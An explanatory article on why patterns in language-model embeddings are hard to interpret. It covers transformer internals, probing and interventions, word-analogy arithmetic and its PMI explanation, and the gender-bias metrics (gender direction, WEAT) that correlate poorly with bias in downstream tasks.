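# Why patterns in language-model embeddings are hard to relate to behaviour and linguistic theory

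## What embeddings are, and what it takes to interpret a pattern in them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. It computes with numbers, so it represents each word, or part of a word, as an embedding, which is a vector (a list) of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions, and nobody decides in advance what any of them should stand for.

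Researchers have repeatedly found ordered patterns in the vectors. The step from "man" to "woman" runs roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". The days of the week lie on a circle. In some models, the distances between the words of a sentence partly reproduce its grammatical tree. Much of this order matches categories linguists already use, such as gender, number and subject. However, several claims that a model has learned the same categories have failed later tests, for reasons that differ from case to case.

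Embeddings build on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words appearing in similar contexts have related meanings. Zellig Harris suggested it in 1954, and J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) traces how vector representations developed. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate concepts on scales such as kind to cruel, which placed each concept at a point in a space. Latent semantic analysis, from the late 1980s, derived such points from counts of words in documents. Word2Vec, published in 2013, trained a small network to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours, and kept the resulting vectors. Words with nearby vectors need not mean the same thing, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same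 contexts.

### Vectors, angles and principal components

Real embeddings are too long to picture, so this example uses four invented ones with three numbers each. "Cat" is (3, 1, 0), "cats" is (3, 1, 2), "dog" is (1, 3, 0) and "dogs" is (1, 3, 2). Each triple is a point in space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Subtracting "cat" from "cats" number by number gives (0, 0, 2), and so does subtracting "dog" from "dogs". The two offsets are parallel, so one could say this space encodes plural along the direction (0, 0, 1). A direction is a line through the space. When a property seems to need more than one line, researchers use the term subspace, which means a flat region of a few dimensions.

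The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. To get it, multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For "cat" and "cats", the dot product is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10 and the lengths are √10 and √14, so the cosine is about 0.85. For "cat" and "dog", the cosine is 6/10, or 0.6. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors don't affect the cosine, so (6, 2, 0), which is twice as long as "cat", has a cosine of exactly 1 with it.

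Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to plot vectors with hundreds of dimensions. It centres the points at zero and finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The four toy words have their centre at (2, 2, 1). They vary most along (1, −1, 0), which separates the cat words from the dog words and accounts for two thirds of the variance. The other third lies along (0, 0, 1), which separates singular from plural. These two components account for all the variance, so a two-dimensional plot of them loses no information.

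Real embeddings are rarely this simple, and PCA ranks directions only by how much variance they explain. If the plural had shifted the vectors by 0.2 instead of 2, it would account for about half a percent of the variance. Anyone who kept only the top component would miss it, even if the model's grammar depended heavily on it.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trace the words "The man I saw yesterday" through Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers, to find out how it predicts "is" rather than "are" as the next word.

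The model first splits the text into tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare words are split into fragments. The split is based on frequency, without regard to linguistic units such as the plural ending. Here it gives five tokens, one per word. Each token has an ID number in a vocabulary of 50,304 entries ("The" is 510, "man" is 637), which identifies its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of 512 numbers per entry. That row is a static embedding. It is the same for "man" in every text, just as Word2Vec has a single vector for "bank", whether the word means a riverbank or a lender.

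From here on five vectors run through the model side by side. Each is a residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of these models, write one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Pythia computes attention and the feed-forward step in parallel from the same input, but this doesn't affect what follows. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the static embedding plus the contributions of all the layers so far. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state, or a contextual embedding because it depends on the surrounding words.

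Information passes from one token's stream to another's only through attention. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head has three matrices that turn a hidden state into a query, a key and a value. To update "yesterday", a head takes the dot product of the query at "yesterday" with the key at each position, divides by the square root of the number of dimensions, and applies the softmax function, which gives positive weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to sum the value vectors, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds it to the stream at "yesterday". If the query there matches the key at "man", most of what the head adds comes from "man". In Pythia and other models that generate text, a token receives information only from itself and the tokens to its left, whereas in BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in blanks, it receives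 information from both sides.

The feed-forward layer works on each stream separately, computing W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ from the stream's vector h. The matrix W₁ expands the vector, the nonlinear function σ transforms each number individually (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and the matrix W₂ brings the vector back to its former size.

Before each of these steps the model normalises the vector. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The newer RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, a layer's input depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length, which is one reason researchers study angles.

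The model predicts the next word from the final hidden state at the last position, which here is "yesterday". An unembedding matrix holds one vector per vocabulary entry. The dot product of each vector with that hidden state is the entry's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary vectors stay fixed, so a word can score high in one context and low in another because the hidden state has changed, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. For "is" to score higher than "are" here, the hidden state must have a larger dot product with the vector for "is" than with the vector for "are". "Yesterday" has no grammatical number, so attention has to carry that information from "man".

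### Why a single number in the list need not mean anything

If we rotate the second and third axes of the toy space by 45 degrees, "cat" becomes (3, 0.71, −0.71) and "cats" becomes (3, 2.12, 0.71). The difference between them is now (0, 1.41, 1.41), so the plural is represented by the second and third numbers instead of the third alone. The cosine between the words is still 0.85, and no distances have changed.

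The same manoeuvre works on a whole transformer. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating the residual stream leaves the output identical if the matrices around it rotate to match. If we multiply the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation Q, and every matrix that reads from the stream by the reverse rotation, each layer receives the same numbers as before. This works with RMSNorm because a rotation does not change a vector's length. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all numbers are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The subtraction therefore has to be moved into the neighbouring matrices first, which does not change the output.

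Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested random rotations on a model with 200 million parameters. The rotations changed its prediction loss, about 3.02, by tiny amounts, far less than retraining from a different random start does.

A claim such as "the 217th number encodes plural" is therefore fragile when it concerns the residual stream, because an equivalent model exists in which the 217th number doesn't encode plural. Claims about directions, angles and distances still hold after a rotation, but they are also less secure than they seem. If we ignore normalisation, any invertible linear change of coordinates, even one that stretches the space and so changes cosines, gives a model with the same predictions. Inside the feed-forward layer, however, σ acts on each number separately, so the axes are part of the computation. Barez and colleagues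 call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

Nothing in the architecture favours particular coordinates of the residual stream, yet Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values. They tentatively attributed these values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's updates separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, because a small model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had no such coordinates.

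### What the vector at a word's position contains

In BERT, the hidden state above "man" depends largely on the other tokens in the input, so it is only partly a vector for "man". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) computed how much each hidden state shifts when one input embedding changes slightly, and expressed each input token's effect as a share of the total. The median share of the token's own input was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger effect than the token itself at 30% of positions.

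A vector dominated by context can still identify its word. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer hidden states back to input embeddings, then looked up the nearest input embedding in the same passage. This recovered the right token 93% of the time, though the passages averaged 58 tokens, so the choice was among dozens of candidates rather than the whole vocabulary.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine between a token's hidden state and its original embedding has dropped substantially by the middle layers, and concludes that deeper vectors no longer correspond to individual words. The drop in cosine alone doesn't support this conclusion, because the cosine also falls when the layers move information about the word into other directions, and a linear map can still recover the word from there. This happens in BERT, where direct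 lookup without a learned map works up to layer 4 and then declines steadily. The paper's warning against treating a deep hidden state as a vector for one word alone is still sound.

Models that generate text add a further complication, because training pulls the final hidden state towards the vector of the *next* token, as *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) shows from the training objective. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) finds that the previous token becomes harder to recover in the last layers of a twelve-layer transformer, where a probe's loss rises from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. Training causes this kind of forgetting. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) uses this to explain why researchers had recovered word identity better from untrained networks, which have not learned to discard their input, than from trained ones.

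In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in text-generating transformers, under standard training assumptions, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. In principle, then, some function, possibly a very complicated one, can compute any property of the prompt from the last token's hidden state alone, although their algorithm for reconstructing the text needs the hidden states at all positions. Showing that a vector contains information about syntax therefore establishes very little. It matters more how simple a function can extract that information, and whether the rest of the model computes anything like that function.

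### Agreement and dependency trees

These patterns concern a fairly small part of linguistics. Grammatical features are properties that a language's rules refer to, such as number (singular or plural), person and tense. Agreement is the matching of grammatical form between words, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A verb agrees with its subject even when other words separate them. In "the keys on the table are", the singular noun "table" comes between the subject and the verb, so a rule that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly produce "is".

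A dependency tree shows these relations by linking each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "The man I saw yesterday sings", "man" depends on "sings", "the" and "saw" depend on "man", and "I" and "yesterday" depend on "saw". "Yesterday" is next to "sings" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "man" is four positions from "sings" but only one link away.

Grammatical categories such as plural are typically all-or-nothing, and they are defined by their place in a system of rules. "Children" and "keys" are both plural because both require "are". Word meanings were once treated similarly, and Millière cites the analysis of "bachelor" as human, male and unmarried. An embedding, however, has only graded quantities, and nothing in it indicates which differences of degree should count as a category.

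### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as singular or plural, from embeddings. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the numbers in the vector by learned weights and adds them up, so in the toy space a probe for plural would put its weight on the third number. A property that a probe can predict is called decodable. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way that high accuracy can mislead. Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe that has only learned to recognise individual words will still get the category right. One safeguard is a control task, in which the same probe must learn random labels. The paper also rejects comparisons between probe scores. A high score shows that the information is available, but doesn't measure how much of the vector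 it accounts for.

An intervention is a change made to a hidden state during a run to see how it affects the output. Erasing a direction w, for example, means replacing h with h − (h · w / |w|²) w. With w = (0, 0, 1), this turns "cats" into (3, 1, 0), which is "cat". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues tested probes this way, by locating a direction with a probe, removing it and measuring how far the model's performance fell. Other interventions add a multiple of a direction (steering) or copy part of a hidden state from one sentence into a run on another (activation patching). Distributed alignment search refines patching by learning which subspace to swap. Encoded information is causally used if altering it changes the output in the predicted way. Barez and colleagues warn that an edit may have no effect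 because the model holds the same information elsewhere, and that an edit that does have an effect may have disturbed other properties too, or worked by a route that plays no part in normal processing.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers use one because single numbers in a network often respond to unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention a unit in an image classifier that responded to lipstick and to wild boars. A common explanation is that models encode more properties than they have dimensions, so properties must share dimensions. The dictionary has many times more entries than the hidden state has numbers, and training forces nearly all of them to zero for any given input. Training needs no labels, and the researcher names an entry afterwards by looking at the texts in which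 it is active. One of the 34 million entries that Anthropic extracted from its model Claude 3 Sonnet was active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. However, the names are human guesses, and no agreed mathematical test shows whether a dictionary has found the units with which the model computes.

### Four questions to ask of a pattern

Interpreting a pattern in embeddings comes down to four questions:

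1. Does it exceed a random baseline?
2. Where does it come from?
3. Does the model use it?
4. Does it match a category of linguistic theory?

A random baseline is the same analysis run on shuffled or random data. It is essential because a flexible method can easily find spurious patterns in vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Abdelhalim and colleagues trained a mapping from BERT's embeddings to human ratings of word properties and obtained a correlation of 0.74. With shuffled ratings they still obtained 0.30, so only the margin above that baseline can be evidence about meaning.

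A pattern may pass that test and still have nothing to do with language. Elhage and colleagues measured the extreme coordinates in the residual stream with a statistic that was far above its chance value in the trained model and fell almost exactly to that value after a random rotation. Sampling chance therefore does not explain these coordinates, and their probable cause is the training algorithm. Other patterns come from word frequency, the way the tokeniser splits words, or word identity. Still others reflect which words occur together in the training text. Those are evidence about language use, but a word-counting program with no grammar might reproduce them.

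Nor does a respectable origin show that a pattern affects the model's behaviour. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined six Pythia models at eight stages of training each. From the earliest stage, linear probes could read the property being studied almost perfectly. Xun then pushed the hidden states along the direction each probe had learned. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the push had no clear effect beyond that of a random direction; in four it made the answers worse, and in one it helped. The test used a single push at a single site, so the models may well use the property through some other direction. But a direction that works well for reading a property evidently need not work well for changing behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the features that the probe and the model share from those that only the probe relies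 on. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing equally large sets of probe-only features.

A vector can also affect a model's answer even when a probe recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such vectors in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where swapping them changes the answer. It also reports final-layer vectors from which a probe reads the count accurately, although swapping them has no effect. A search that begins with probes will miss the middle-layer vectors.

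If an intervention changes the verb from "are" to "is", the model uses something related to number, but this may not be the plural as linguists define it. Among the dictionary entries that Solinsky and Pakhomov extracted from Pythia-70m, one appeared to mark plural nouns for people, such as "children", rather than plural nouns in general. Another affected the verb only when other words stood between it and the subject. Neither distinction affects whether English uses "are". A set of such entries might together cover all plurals, or it might leave gaps where the model makes errors. Testing this requires the cases linguists use to distinguish the plural from patterns that resemble it: "deer" after "one" and after "two", subjects far from their verbs, and singular nouns placed between subject and verb.

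## The difference between "man" and "woman": word analogies and gender bias

The best-known pattern in embeddings is an offset, the difference between two word vectors. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and add the result to the vector for "king", the nearest word is supposed to be "queen". Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported this in 2013 for static embeddings. By 2016 researchers were using the same offset to measure sexism in embeddings. That raised the practical question of whether a program treats men and women differently if the vectors it is built on have a strong gender bias.

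### How word2vec gets its vectors

Word2vec moves through a text one word at a time and pairs each word with its neighbours within a fixed window, for example five words on either side. It keeps a word vector w for each word, used when the word is at the centre of the window, and a context vector c, used when the word is a neighbour. In "the king wore a heavy crown", "king" and "crown" form one of these real pairs. For each real pair, the program also draws k random words, favouring common ones, and makes false pairs such as "king" with "Tuesday".

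The score of a pair is the dot product w · c. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns this score into an estimated probability that the pair is real. Training adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · c′)

where c belongs to the real neighbour and the sum runs over the k random words c′. One step on the example moves "king" towards the context vector of "crown" and away from that of "Tuesday". Words with many neighbours in common, such as "king" and "queen", end up with similar word vectors because training has pulled them towards the same context vectors. Most users keep only the word vectors.

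### Scoring an analogy

To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", the standard method computes woman − man + king and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. With the invented vectors below, the sum is (4, 3, 0) − (4, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 4) = (1, 3, 4).

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with (1, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1, 4) | 0.92 |
| queen | (3, 2, 3) | 0.88 |
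| prince | (2, 0, 3) | 0.76 |
| woman | (4, 3, 0) | 0.51 |
| man | (4, 1, 0) | 0.33 |

The word with the highest cosine to king − man + woman is "king" itself, so the literal answer is that man is to woman as king is to king. The standard programs exclude the three words in the question, so they return "queen" instead. The offset does contribute something in this example. Without it, the nearest permitted neighbour of "king" would be "prince", whose cosine with "king" is 0.92, against 0.85 for "queen".

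Real embeddings behave much like the invented ones. The usual benchmark, which Mikolov's group released with word2vec, has 19,544 questions about relations such as capitals, currencies, plurals and comparatives. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) used it to test a widely used set of vectors trained on Google News. The standard method answered 74% of the questions correctly when it could not return the input words, and 21% when it could return any word.

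### How much of the accuracy comes from the offset

Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers makes sense if the aim is to solve analogies, since a person would also rule out "king". It becomes a problem when researchers use high accuracy as evidence that the space encodes gender, or plural, as a consistent direction. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) found that without this exclusion, the nearest word was the third word of the question ("king") in 93% of cases and the second ("woman") in another 5%.

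Linzen then compared the method with baselines that don't use the offset properly. One returned the nearest neighbour of the third word, and it got 70% of plurals right because a plural such as "bananas" is usually the closest word to its singular. Another applied the offset backwards and got 45% of plurals right. Across all categories, the full method scored 60% in one of three sets of vectors, 36 points above the nearest-neighbour baseline. The offset therefore helps, but how much it helps varies a lot between relations.

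If a fixed offset leads from "Athens" to "Greece", its negative should lead back equally well. Reversing the questions, however, lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. The fall for American cities, from 69% to 17%, is weaker evidence against a fixed offset, because many cities share a state and their offsets therefore cannot all be the same.

*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) repeated the exercise on a harder test with 98,000 questions about 40 relations. Accuracy dropped as the distance between the third word and the answer grew. It was 59% for inflection (follow, follows), where the two forms occur in similar contexts, and 8% for derivation (mad, madness), where the part of speech often changes. Rasa's *Failing Word Analogies*, a teaching page, gives an example of how little the offset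 can matter when the answer is close by. In its vectors, king − slow + fast is nearer to "queen" than king − man + woman is.

Closeness doesn't explain every failure. Rogers and colleagues tested whether ten different example pairs would lead from "marry" to "remarry". "Apply" and "reapply" did, but "tell" and "retell" led to "betrothed", "appear" and "reappear" to "marries", and "adjust" and "readjust" to "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so the offsets for "re-" must differ from verb to verb.

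### Testing the offsets against shuffled pairs

These criticisms leave open whether the vectors lack the regularity or the test is just bad at finding it. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two possibilities. Write the question as a is to a* as b is to b*, with offsets oₐ = a* − a and o_b = b* − b. Ignoring the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

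(b + oₐ) · b* = b · b* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b

Only the middle term measures whether the two offsets are parallel. The first measures how similar "king" is to "queen", and in the Google News vectors it was nearly always larger than the middle term. Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, although some earlier critics had suggested they were too short to matter. The problem is that the offsets point in rather different directions.

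Deciding whether offsets are parallel enough to count as a regularity requires a random baseline, because even offsets between mismatched words can be broadly parallel. If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, the step from "France" to "Beijing" will resemble the step from "China" to "Paris". Fournier and colleagues therefore kept the same words but shuffled how they were paired, and calculated how often two true offsets were more alike than two shuffled ones. This pairing consistency score is 0.5 at chance and 1 if the true offsets are always more parallel.

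| Type of relation | Mean cosine between true offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (argue, argument) | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge (Greece, Athens) | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (sofa, couch) | 0.031 | 0.539 |

The mean cosine alone is misleading. Pairs that matched the starting words of one relation with the end words of an unrelated one sometimes had more parallel offsets (0.26) than genuine world-knowledge pairs (0.198). Judged by pairing consistency, inflection is a real regularity, derivation is a weaker one, and the last two types are only slightly above chance.

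The vectors may also contain a relation without storing it as one fixed offset. Rogers and colleagues tried a method that first trains a classifier on examples such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", and then looks for the word closest to "king" that the classifier accepts. This method did considerably better than vector addition, and it did just as well when the input words were allowed as answers. Like vector addition, it worked best when the answer was close to the starting word.

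### Why parallel offsets arise

The regularities that survive these tests have a fairly simple explanation in word counts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

If "crown" occurs near "king" twenty times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 20, or about 3. A PMI of zero means the words co-occur as often as chance predicts.

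The slides *Analogies Explained Towards Understanding Word Embeddings* build on a result from 2014, when Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that word2vec approximates a table of PMI values. Suppose the text contains N pairs. The real pair (w, c) comes up N p(w, c) times, and the random draws produce the same pair about kN p(w) p(c) times. If x stands for the dot product w · c, training tries to maximise

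N p(w, c) log σ(x) + kN p(w) p(c) log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x = p(w, c) / (k p(w) p(c)), and so

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Each word's vector has only a few hundred numbers, so the vectors are a compressed approximation of a table with tens of thousands of columns.

Parallel offsets follow from one further assumption about the text. For every context word c,

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

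For example, if "he" is five times as frequent near "king" as near "queen", it must also be five times as frequent near "man" as near "woman". "Crown" will have a different ratio, perhaps close to 1, but again the same one for both pairs. Since PMI(w, c) equals log p(c | w) − log p(c), taking logarithms gives

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c)

We can now replace each PMI with a dot product, and log k cancels:

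(king − queen) · c = (man − woman) · c

This holds for every context vector c. If the context vectors span the whole space, two vectors that have the same dot product with all of them must be identical. Therefore king − queen = man − woman, and adding the offset woman − man to king gives exactly queen.

But why should the ratios match? Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive them from a simplified model of vocabulary. Each word is a list of d binary attributes, such as feminine or not and royal or not. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by some factor, independently of the other attributes. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

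PMI(i, j) = Σₖ log P⁽ᵏ⁾(αᵢ, αⱼ)

Here P⁽ᵏ⁾ is the factor for attribute k. It depends only on the two words' values of that attribute, αᵢ and αⱼ. Changing a word from masculine to feminine alters only one term of the sum. The change is the same whether or not the word is royal, so the offsets are exactly parallel.

The model also explains why vectors built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios solve more analogies than vectors built from the ratios themselves, a difference Korchinski and colleagues confirmed on Wikipedia text. Without the logarithm, combinations of attributes such as "feminine and royal" get their own dimensions, which disturb the parallelogram. Roughly one dimension per attribute is enough when the logarithm is used. In simulations with eight attributes, the logarithmic vectors solved every analogy once they had at least eight dimensions.

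Analogies also hold when researchers delete the direct evidence for them. Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrence counts to zero for all pairs in a given relation, such as "king" with "queen", and accuracy hardly fell. The model predicts this, because the offset depends on how the two words co-occur with the entire vocabulary, and their co-occurrence with each other is a single entry in a huge table.

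The theory doesn't show that real words consist of independent attributes. Korchinski and colleagues call their model a great simplification and point to ambiguous words such as "bank". The uneven results for "re-" suggest that real attributes often interact with the rest of a word's meaning. The derivation does settle where the pattern can come from, though: counting neighbours and compressing the logarithms is enough, with no grammar and no neural network. (Related theory about word statistics also accounts for the circles formed by weekdays and months.)

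### Is the offset a semantic feature?

The offset from "man" to "woman" looks like a semantic feature, "female", of the kind used in the traditional analysis of "bachelor". The attributes in the 2025 model also look very similar to such features, although Korchinski and colleagues took them from psychology, where experimenters ask people to list the properties of things.

Rogers and colleagues advise against this reading. Long before embeddings, linguists found such features hard to define. The features also covered only part of the vocabulary and required either-or choices that people don't seem to make. The arithmetic is also a problem, because the order of addition makes no difference. Remarry − marry + write is a reasonable way to get "rewrite". Write − marry + remarry gives the same sum, but it is hard to say what adding the difference between writing and marrying to "remarry" would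 mean.

Human judgements don't fit the parallelogram model very well either. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the model with people's ratings of how similar two relations are. It captured some relations better than others, and they argue that the geometry of vector spaces imposes limits. People may find *a* more like *b* than *b* like *a*, but cosine similarity is the same in both directions, a well-known difficulty that Rogers and colleagues also mention.

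### The gender direction

The PMI derivation does not distinguish what "woman" means from what people write about women. If "nurse" occurs near "she" more often than "doctor" does, training will tend to move the vector for "nurse" in the feminine direction.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) measured gender bias in word embeddings. They took the differences between the vectors of pairs such as "she" and "he" and used principal component analysis to find the main direction that the differences share. The dot product of a word's vector with this gender direction indicates how far the word leans towards one gender. They also searched for pairs of words whose offset was parallel to the one between "she" and "he", and asked people to judge whether each pair was appropriate, as "king" and "queen" would be, or a stereotype, as "doctor"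 and "nurse" would be. To reduce the bias, they removed the gender direction from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral.

The analogies became famous, but they are poor evidence. Nissim and colleagues reran three of them with the standard method:

| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
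| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The usual rule excludes the input words, so "doctor" could not have been the answer no matter how fair the vectors were. But the right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are fair, because the method nearly always returns an input word when those are allowed. It would probably return "doctor" even for quite biased vectors.

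The results also depend on settings that seem technical. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the 50,000 most frequent words and limited how far apart the vectors of a pair could be. With those settings, the female counterpart of "doctor" is "midwife". With 10,000 words it is "nurse", and with 100,000 it is "gynecologist", which is just too rare to be in the top 50,000. It is also unclear which relation the question is about, since a gynecologist is a doctor *for* women. In the same way, these vectors complete "man is to doctor as dog is to" with "veterinarian".

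Researchers' expectations can distort the results further. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper whose title included the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally reversed the query, pairing "caucasian" with "criminal", but still found a word that fitted the stereotype by looking down the list of answers. In a later version of the paper, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

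Embeddings are still biased, as Nissim and colleagues say plainly. The gender direction is a convenient summary of the gender associations in an embedding space, but Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that removing it leaves most of them in place. Words with the same stereotype still cluster together, so one can recover a word's former bias from its neighbours. For example, "nurse" and "receptionist" may both lose their component along g, but their vectors still reflect the other contexts they share.

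### The Word Embedding Association Test

The measure that largely replaced analogies is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. WEAT needs two sets of target words, such as career words X and family words Y, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words A and female words B. The association of a single word w is

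s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

with the means taken over all a in A and all b in B. The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. Suppose that career words average 0.06, family words average −0.04, and the standard deviation is 0.08. The effect size is then 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25, which means that career words lean towards the male words. A value of zero would mean no difference.

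WEAT does not rely on excluding words from the possible answers, and it averages over whole lists of words instead of relying on one striking example. But it still measures angles between vectors, and researchers call such a measure *intrinsic*. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) uses *extrinsic* for measures of the bias that appears when a system performs a task.

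### Do biased vectors make biased programs?

Much work on removing bias from embeddings assumed that a lower intrinsic bias score would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this assumption, so they trained hundreds of models to test it (*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, 2020).

They started with embeddings from word2vec and from fastText, a similar program that also uses fragments of words. They then made some embeddings less biased and others more biased, using two methods. In the first, they altered the training text. Deleting stereotypical sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces the bias, and deleting sentences that go against the stereotype increases it. In the second, they adjusted finished embeddings by moving chosen words, such as "she" and "analyst", closer together or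 further apart. They avoided erasing a gender direction because they expected, from Gonen and Goldberg's result, that this would change WEAT without changing much else.

Each embedding then went, unaltered, into a program trained for one of two tasks:

- **Coreference resolution** means working out which word a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, has sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", each with a twin in which the pronoun's gender is swapped. A biased program does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job.
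- **Hate speech detection** was tested on English and Spanish tweets. Here the bias is the gap in performance between tweets aimed at different groups: men and women in English, and women or migrants compared with others in Spanish.

For both tasks they calculated the gap in precision (the share of the program's positive decisions that are correct) and in recall (the share of true cases that it finds). They then correlated these gaps with WEAT scores. The paper shows the correlations in scatterplots and describes them in words, but doesn't include a table of coefficients.

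| Task | Relation between WEAT and the performance gap |
|---|---|
| Coreference, English | Moderate positive with word2vec, for precision and recall; none with fastText |
| Hate speech, English | None overall; for recall, positive when the finished vectors were adjusted and negative when the text was altered |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | No positive correlation; moderate negative for precision with fastText |
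| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | No overall trend; positive only for recall, with fastText and altered text |

If WEAT were a usable predictor, all of these would be clearly positive. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it to measure progress in removing bias from models, though they still consider it suitable for describing bias in human texts. Results were already inconsistent with the unmodified English embeddings. With fastText, the hate speech detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower, although both embeddings came from the same kind of data.

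The Spanish experiments also showed that grammatical gender can distort the measure. Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, which determines the form of the articles and adjectives that go with them. *Ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel) are all feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender have more similar embeddings, presumably in part because they occur with the same articles. The existing Spanish version of WEAT, a literal translation of the English, used almost exclusively feminine nouns for both science and art, so its scores reflected grammatical gender as well as attitudes to women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to write new lists, balanced with masculine and feminine pairs such as *científico* and *científica*.

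### A dispute about matching the measures

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the intrinsic and extrinsic measures had mostly captured different biases. One WEAT test measures whether mathematics is closer to male words than art is. WinoBias tests whether a program treats physicians as men and secretaries as women. Both concern gender, but an embedding could easily have one bias without the other.

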